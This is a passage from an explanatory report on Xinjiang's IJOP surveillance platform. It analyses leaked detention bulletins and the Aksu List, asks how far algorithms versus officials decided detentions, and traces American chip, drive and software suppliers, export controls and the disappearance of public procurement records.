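| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kizilsu (Kezhou) | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |
| Total as stated | 24,412 | 15,683 | 706 | 67% |

The prefecture figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total. The figures for people under surveillance don't match their stated total either, and two of them reappear in the next list, so someone may have made a copying error in the original or in the English translation. The figures for the camps and for criminal detention do match their totals. Using 24,612 would lower the share of flagged people sent to the camps only to 63.7%.

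About two-thirds of the flags that week led to detention. This figure measures how officials responded to the flags, not whether the flags were accurate. Judging their accuracy would require knowing how many of the 24,412 people flagged were planning violence, and how many others planning violence the platform missed. If the platform had chosen names at random and officials had still sent 64% of those people to camps, the bulletin would contain the same percentages.

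The command seems to have expected detention as the normal result. It labelled some people under investigation "temporarily unable to be detained", and none of the four outcomes was a finding of innocence. The instructions allowed some leniency, such as letting a public official with no apparent problem sign a guarantee, or giving a student "criticism and education". The bulletin reports that some records belonged to people who had moved away or died, and that some phones were not in their users' names. The command called cases like these "risks within risks" and told local officials to try harder. It issued the bulletin on the last day of the week in question, so officials had settled most of the cases within days.

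### The reasons on the Aksu List

Bulletin No. 14 gives totals but not the reasons individuals were detained. Those reasons appear in "List of IJOP Trainees", a spreadsheet from part of Aksu prefecture that names more than 2,000 people whom the authorities detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. Radio Free Asia gave the spreadsheet to Human Rights Watch in August 2020. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the entries, which usually explain the detention in a sentence or two.

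The platform flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry lists four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch called the number, Ms. T's sister answered. The sister had heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was now working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

Other people were on the list for using Zapya, travelling to Beijing without telling local officials, or repeatedly switching off their phones. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and later let his wife wear a veil. A woman had visited Kashgar once and spent one night in Hotan, both in 2013. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10% of cases, but accused none of these people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of them were listed because of someone else, such as a relative who had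 downloaded forbidden material.

The list is better evidence than the bulletin of what the flags meant, and it counts heavily against China's claim that the technology targeted criminals "with precision". But it covers only people detained in one area, so it can't show how many others the platform flagged and officials let go.

### China's reply and the checks on the documents

China's embassy in London told The Guardian that the China Cables were "pure fabrication and fake news", and denied there were any detention camps. ICIJ's *About the China Cables Investigation* says linguists and Xinjiang specialists, including Adrian Zenz, were confident the documents were genuine, and that former detainees corroborated their contents. Another leaked file, which *The Karakax List* analyses, also mentions the platform, but it came from the same source as the China Cables, so it is weaker confirmation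 than a file from an independent source would be.

In checks of the Aksu List, Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as those of close relatives. Human Rights Watch compared nearly 200 ID numbers with an official court blacklist and found two matches. It also traced 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers to WeChat accounts, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. A search for 20 named convicts in the public database of court verdicts found none of them, though that database is far from complete.

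The dates also suggest that the spreadsheet is authentic. Radio Free Asia's source sent it in late 2018, before Human Rights Watch had published its analysis of the app and a year before the China Cables came out. A forger would have had to guess that Zapya appeared in the bulletins, and that phones going off-grid appeared in both the bulletins and the app.

### How much an algorithm decided

In her 2022 interview with Barboza, Lin said it was awful that a million people could be interned "because an algorithm said that they might be a danger to the state". Even a simple rule that checks whether a driver owns the car is an algorithm, and rules like it did flag people to the police. At the pace of that week in June 2017, the four southern prefectures alone would have sent a million people to camps in about 64 weeks. But nobody has shown that the pace lasted, and the title "List of IJOP Trainees"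 suggests that other inmates were sent there by other means.

An official who had worked with the platform described some of those routes to Human Rights Watch in mid-2019. At first, the official said, the authorities arrested people for spreading terrorism videos, funding a militant group or taking part in riots. Later "there were quotas for arrests in all the locales", and officials began picking up people who argued with neighbours, drank or seemed lazy, and accusing them of extremism. Such quotas could lead to mass detentions regardless of what the software found.

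Officials could also make the platform less harsh. The same official said that when it first went live, the village committee and police could take someone away just because evaluators had marked them "suspicious". Later the evaluators rarely used the mark. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, wait for him to say yes, then fill in the form. They had too many checks to do them all properly, and the official couldn't say whether they did this out of conscience or tiredness. Flags also led to detention about a third as often in Kizilsu as in Hotan, although the two prefectures may have had different kinds of cases.

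Much of the information was human opinion. The Aksu List described people as "generally untrustworthy", as having "complex social ties" or as belonging to the generation born after 1980, and it recorded that one man had not paid rent on his land. According to Michigan Public's review of the book, reports by officials who stayed with Uyghur families were another ground for detention. In Urumqi, the authorities rewarded residents for informing. Police in one district complained that people were sending in "filler", including reports of children urinating in a lift.

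The documents show a more limited role for machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following written rules. Facial recognition depends on machine learning, and it can identify a person but cannot determine whether that person is dangerous. In one week of April 2018, police in the Qidaowan area of Urumqi used facial recognition on 935 people and searched the phones of 2,057, but found no suspects. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who reviewed the database, took the face scans as a sign that the use of AI was growing.

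ICIJ describes the platform as using artificial intelligence, but Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system used big-data algorithms and thought it might be less sophisticated than advertised. The bulletins mention tags with different "weights" and call for harsher treatment of people with several tags. This may be the rating Chin meant, and a computer can calculate it by adding up the weights. CETC and the Xinjiang police wanted to go further, and in 2017 they set up a laboratory in Urumqi with researchers from the Ministry of Public Security. Its research topics included predicting people's behaviour from their phones and movements, but that is not evidence that a trained model was choosing people for the camps that year.

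Lin's remark therefore fairly describes how police came to notice many people, but it leaves out the officials who set the quotas, supplied the opinions and made the decisions. She and Chin gave a fuller account three months later in *Josh Chin and Liza Lin. Surveillance State* (China Leadership Monitor, 2022), where they say that AI "has not eliminated human labor so much as it has shifted it". They give Xinjiang as the clearest example because so many people there had to collect data and staff checkpoints. They add that some of the abilities people attribute to Chinese surveillance are exaggerated or invented, and that this hardly matters to the party as long as people believe they are being watched.

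### Outside Xinjiang and after 2018

Lin told Barboza that Xinjiang had "a lot of predictive policing" but that she didn't believe it was "uniformly rolled out across the country". She saw surveillance elsewhere as mainly retrospective, letting the authorities easily retrace someone's steps after that person had done something wrong. She and Chin told China Leadership Monitor that, before the pandemic, police in other regions reserved intensive real-time tracking for particular groups, such as criminal suspects, drug users and dissidents.

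A procurement document from January 2020 is one sign that the platform itself spread beyond Xinjiang. According to the document, CETC built an IJOP system in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about $43 million. Human Rights Watch could not establish how police there used the system.

By 2018 and 2019, officials within Xinjiang were also using the platform to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose model party members. In Turpan they used it to select politically reliable people for "labour transfer", a programme that sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. Human Rights Watch's evidence on the platform ends in 2020, so it does not show whether police in Xinjiang still rely on it in 2026 or have changed its rules.

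## The companies that supplied the equipment

A subsidiary of the state-owned contractor CETC supplied Xinjiang's police data platform, and Chinese companies such as Hikvision sold police the cameras. But many of the chips and hard drives inside Chinese surveillance equipment were American. Lin established this for China as a whole, largely from government tenders and contracts. She had less evidence on Xinjiang itself, and later investigations have added to it.

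### How Lin read the contracts

Lin told Beketova that her rule is to confirm what unnamed sources say, either directly with data or indirectly through other people. She checked the tip about Silicon Valley against hundreds of government contracts. Some of the buyers wanted hard drives made by Seagate or Western Digital, she told Barboza, and others wanted a specific Intel or Nvidia chip. The Journal also asked the companies to respond.

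Police had few alternatives. Seagate, Western Digital and Japan's Toshiba control most of the world market for cheap hard drives, and Lin told The China Project that no Chinese company made a chip powerful enough to replace Nvidia's or Intel's in facial recognition.

Tenders and signed contracts show what police asked for and what they agreed to buy, but they don't prove that the equipment arrived or that anyone used it as planned. The manufacturer may also have had no part in the sale, because police can buy through a reseller or get a chip inside another company's product.

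Even when the documents state a repressive purpose, they don't show that the manufacturer knew about it. *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*, by the surveillance research publication IPVM, describes at least eight Chinese police projects that required Intel and Nvidia chips for software that picks out Uyghurs. Intel told IPVM that it had not known about this use, and condemned it. Nvidia did not reply.

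Lin told Barboza that many American companies were "actively marketing their chips to public security". Such marketing is evidence that a company knew it was seeking police customers, though it may not have known which force would end up with its products or what that force would do with them.

### The November 2019 story

Lin and Chin's November 2019 story described American companies selling parts to Chinese surveillance firms, investing in them and, in one case, owning almost half the firm. The Hill's *US tech companies behind much of China’s massive surveillance industry* reports the main findings and the companies' replies.

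Seagate and Western Digital had sold hard drives to Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance systems. Hikvision told the Journal it had worked in Xinjiang, including at one "education and training center", the official name for an internment camp. Intel had given seed money, chips and technical help to NetPosa, whose customers included the Ministry of Public Security and police in dozens of cities. NetPosa also reportedly did surveillance work in Xinjiang, and Intel was still selling it chips.

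Hewlett Packard Enterprise owned 49% of New H3C, a Chinese maker of network equipment. H3C's marketing material listed the city of Aksu as a customer for its switches, which connect the devices on a network. Satellite images suggested that Aksu had several camps.

The Aksu finding is the strongest of these on Xinjiang, because H3C confirmed to Hewlett Packard Enterprise that authorities in the region had bought its equipment. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had not known about the sales and was looking into them. It described the equipment as ordinary office technology and said H3C had no role in how the authorities used it. Switches can carry data for hospitals as well as for surveillance cameras, so the sale alone doesn't connect H3C to the camps.

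The evidence on hard drives was less direct. Lin and Chin could show that Hikvision bought American drives and had worked at a camp, but not that the drives were in the camp. Three years later, Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* found that police agencies in Xinjiang appeared to have bought a small number of Seagate and Western Digital drives (at least 481) in early to mid 2022, some of them designed for surveillance.

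Western Digital told the Journal that it recognised "the gravity of the allegations" and did not sell to the Chinese government. The denial could be true even if police were using its drives, since Hikvision or a reseller could have supplied them. Seagate said it obeyed the law and was watching the situation. Intel said its processors were general-purpose products sold through many distributors, and that it could not always know or control what customers made with them. That is a reasonable answer for chips bought from a distributor, but a weak one in the case of NetPosa, a police supplier that Intel had helped to fund. Xinjiang's government said that monitoring public places for safety was accepted international practice.

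Lin and Chin also tried to measure how common such ties were. In November 2018 the government-backed China Security and Protection Industry Association honoured 37 Chinese companies for their contributions to the surveillance industry. Lin told Barboza that about half of them had ties to American companies. The ZeroHedge post *Here Are More US Tech Giants Propping Up China’s Vast Surveillance State* (Durden, 2019) quotes the Journal's exact count of 17, or 46%.

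The Journal counted only relationships that the companies had publicly disclosed, so the true number may be higher. But a tie could be an investment, a commercial partnership or a supply of parts, and the count doesn't reflect its size. The industry had singled out the 37 companies for praise, and they worked across the country, so the figure can't be applied to Xinjiang's suppliers in particular.

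### From systems to components

Lin told The China Project that around 2000, Sun Microsystems, Cisco, Canada's Nortel and Germany's Siemens went to one of China's first police technology fairs to sell whole systems, and that Sun helped build the first national fingerprint database. Twenty years later, she said, American companies were "not selling systems, they're selling components".

In September 2025, the Associated Press published a three-year investigation of much of this history. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" the Chinese surveillance state. According to *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Associated Press, 2025), the reporters had more than 20,000 leaked emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. They also had thousands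 of pages of classified blueprints and accounts from Huadi, a state-owned military contractor, and more than 4,000 procurement bids from the magazine ChinaFile.

Lin had reported mainly from the buyers' side, but these leaks came from inside the suppliers. The reporters checked the Landasoft material against phone numbers and public records. Three outside specialists judged the classified documents authentic, and one of them, Conor Healy of IPVM, called it "effectively inconceivable" that they were not.

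According to the blueprints, IBM worked with Huadi in 2009 on the second phase of the Golden Shield, the national programme to computerise Chinese policing. Their work included a counterterrorism system for the army and the secret police. In August 2009, a month after the Urumqi riots, an IBM pamphlet cited the violence and promised officials that its technology could "prevent problems before they happen". This is the basis for Kang's claim that American companies brought predictive policing to China. IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it did not know of anyone abusing the systems today.

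The Landasoft files connect IBM to Xinjiang, though less directly. In 2011 IBM acquired i2, a program that police use to find links between people, and licensed Landasoft to sell it to Chinese police. Landasoft then developed its own version. "The platform is developed based on i2," one of its project managers wrote. Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015, and Kang reports that its software powered the IJOP. CETC's subsidiary also supplied the IJOP, so Landasoft's program was presumably only part of it.

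IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of i2 ever going to Xinjiang's police. But Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* reports that the leaked emails show IBM's agents did sell i2 to them. Both could be true if an agent made the sale and IBM kept no record of the final customer. By IBM's dates, it cut ties before Landasoft won its own contracts, and Kang presents no evidence that IBM helped with the copying. The files therefore support the conclusion that software used in the detentions was modeled on an IBM product, which is a weaker claim than that IBM supplied the software.

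Other evidence came from people who had worked in the system. Three engineers employed by the Xinjiang government said that by 2009 its police and data systems were running on IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products, and the Associated Press confirmed this from contracts. In May 2017 Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher officials had put in charge of monitoring her building in Urumqi, watched a local official click "Push Alert" in the Landasoft program, and the screen filled with names of people to detain and interrogate. Sidik also noticed Oracle, Microsoft and Intel logos on the office's computers, and recalls the official saying that a lot of money had been spent on foreign technology.

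These findings mostly fit Lin's history. IBM was helping design whole systems in 2009, while the later American products in Xinjiang were mainly chips, drives, databases and cloud software. Engineers told the Associated Press that foreign software was irreplaceable because it performed well and worked with the American systems already in place. Recorded Future had identified the same two reasons in 2022, according to Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens*.

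But some companies still sold more than parts. In 2019 Dell and the Chinese firm Yitu promoted a police laptop with "all-race recognition". Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold cloud software and storage to police, or to bodies that gave data to police, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022. Thermo Fisher, a biotechnology company, advertised DNA kits to Chinese police as suitable for "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans" until the Associated Press contacted it in August 2025. Thermo Fisher had stopped selling in Xinjiang in 2021, and said the kits could not tell ethnic groups apart.

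### What the companies could have known

Most of the companies that answered the Associated Press said they had obeyed export laws, and they may well be right. The United States banned sales of police equipment to China after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but the ban doesn't cover newer technology or general-purpose products. Four lawyers told the reporters that the sales could go against at least the spirit of the law. Raj Bhala, a trade law specialist at the University of Kansas, spoke only of "possible" violations and said more facts were needed. The Associated Press (2025) reported in October that the US government had allowed and even helped with such sales, so legality is a poor test of whether a company acted responsibly.

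The other common defence is that nobody can follow a chip to its final user. Lin called this "a bit of a cop-out", because companies could find out more about their customers if they tried. Chin told Coda Story that chip makers can't control every buyer, but could almost certainly do more. Lin's reporting partly supports the companies. In 2022, while writing about a new American restriction on an Nvidia chip, she searched for the chip on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, and found several sellers. A manufacturer can vet its distributors, but has much less control over a shop that buys from one of them.

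The defence is weaker for companies that advertised directly to police. In 2022 Seagate advertised drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that would help police "control key persons". "Key persons" is the official term for people on a watch list. Seagate therefore knew what police wanted the drives for, even if it didn't know where each drive went.

A Commonweal review of Chin and Lin's book objects that most of their examples date from the early 2000s, and that selling hardware doesn't make a company a "co-creator" of the surveillance state. The Huadi blueprints partly rebut this, since they show IBM helping with design in 2009. The objection still has merit for companies that sold only drives or processors because, although they made the systems cheaper and better, Chinese officials decided whom to watch and detain.

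### The data centres

The procurement records continue into 2025. Mishel Kondi of C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates security issues through public data, searched for mentions of data centres in about 420,000 projects that authorities in Xinjiang had approved. In *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026) reports that Intel processors appear across the matching projects. Some also require compatibility with Nvidia and AMD products, and others rely on Dell, HP, Microsoft or Cisco.

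The most detailed example is a contract from October 2024, worth 796,900 yuan (about $113,000), for a "smart campus" at Yanqi Vocational Technical School. It provides for 15 Hikvision face-recognition terminals, ten at building entrances and five in the cafeteria. Each can store 50,000 faces and identify one in less than 0.2 seconds. If a student breaks curfew, the system sends an alert with a photograph. Ten desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards handle the images.

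These are ordinary gaming cards, well below the level at which US export controls apply. C4ADS (2026) lists facial recognition hardware among the school's American technology in its website summary, but the terminals come from Hikvision, a Chinese company. The contract shows what the school ordered, and the work was not due to finish until March 2025, so it doesn't establish that the system is running. A vocational school is not necessarily an internment camp, although critics have described vocational schools in the region as places of indoctrination. Kondi warns against generalizing from the case studies.

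Kondi's other case is China Telecom's subsidiary in Xinjiang, which had at least four data centres there in March 2026. It also has contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions. In 2021 the US government barred Americans from trading China Telecom's shares, but it did not put the company on the Entity List, the trade blacklist that would restrict its purchases of American hardware. C4ADS wants the government to add it.

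### The Entity List and the chip controls

In October 2019, the Commerce Department added 28 state security bureaus and technology companies to the Entity List, My TechDecisions reported. The list became the main American response to surveillance in Xinjiang. Eight of the additions were surveillance companies, including Hikvision, and American companies now needed a licence to sell them certain technology. Hikvision's American suppliers declined to tell the Journal whether they were still selling to it.

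Lin told Barboza that it was hard to tell whether the listings worked. SenseTime, the facial-recognition company she and Chin had visited in 2017, disclosed when it went public that the restriction applied to one Beijing entity, so American companies could still sell to its other entities. Lin saw the list partly as a political message, since Washington had not used it for human rights before Donald Trump's first presidency. The list also restricts only what a company can buy from America, so Hikvision could still sell its terminals to a school in Xinjiang.

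In October 2022 the United States went further and cut Chinese companies off from high-performance chips. It wanted to slow the development of AI weapons. Lin told Gaslit Nation in August 2023 that it also wanted to slow the development of digital surveillance. She said Chinese companies were rationing the chips they had, buying others on the black market and combining older ones, but these workarounds were less effective or more expensive. When the interviewer suggested that Chinese AI had slowed down, Lin replied, "I think that's safe to conclude."

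Her judgement was reasonable, but by late 2026 the delay looked small. The best Chinese models were only months behind the leading American ones, and nobody knows how close they would have been without the controls. Restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, according to C4ADS, whose *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for stricter checks on their resellers and distributors. Washington had also wavered. In July 2025, 20 former officials and security specialists criticised a deal for Nvidia to sell its H20 AI chip to China and give the US government 15% of the revenue.

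The controls may matter even less for surveillance. Companies need powerful chips to train large models, but the Yanqi contract shows that a school can track its students with graphics cards that need no licence. The Associated Press found that the flow of American technology to Chinese surveillance had slowed considerably since 2019, after sanctions and public outrage over Xinjiang. By then, Chinese companies could build on the technology they had already bought and, in some cases, replace it.

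### The contracts disappear

Lin could do this work because Chinese agencies used to publish what they bought. She told Beketova that government contracts freely available about a decade ago "have been pulled" because the authorities don't want outsiders to know what software or how many cameras they are buying. Turkistan Times' *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales* (2023) reports that IPVM made a similar complaint in 2023, after obtaining a $6 million Hikvision contract. Under the contract, Hikvision supplied a county in Hainan, at the opposite end of the country from Xinjiang, with technology that could identify Uyghurs.

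Anyone repeating Lin's search would now have to rely on saved copies, such as ChinaFile's collection, or on leaks like the Landasoft emails, which outsiders can't check as easily as a public tender. Some records survive, as Kondi's search shows, but the authorities have most reason to remove the police contracts. The remaining documents could therefore make surveillance spending look smaller and more civilian than it is. If Intel and Seagate appear less often in future searches, police may have switched to Chinese parts or stopped publishing their orders.
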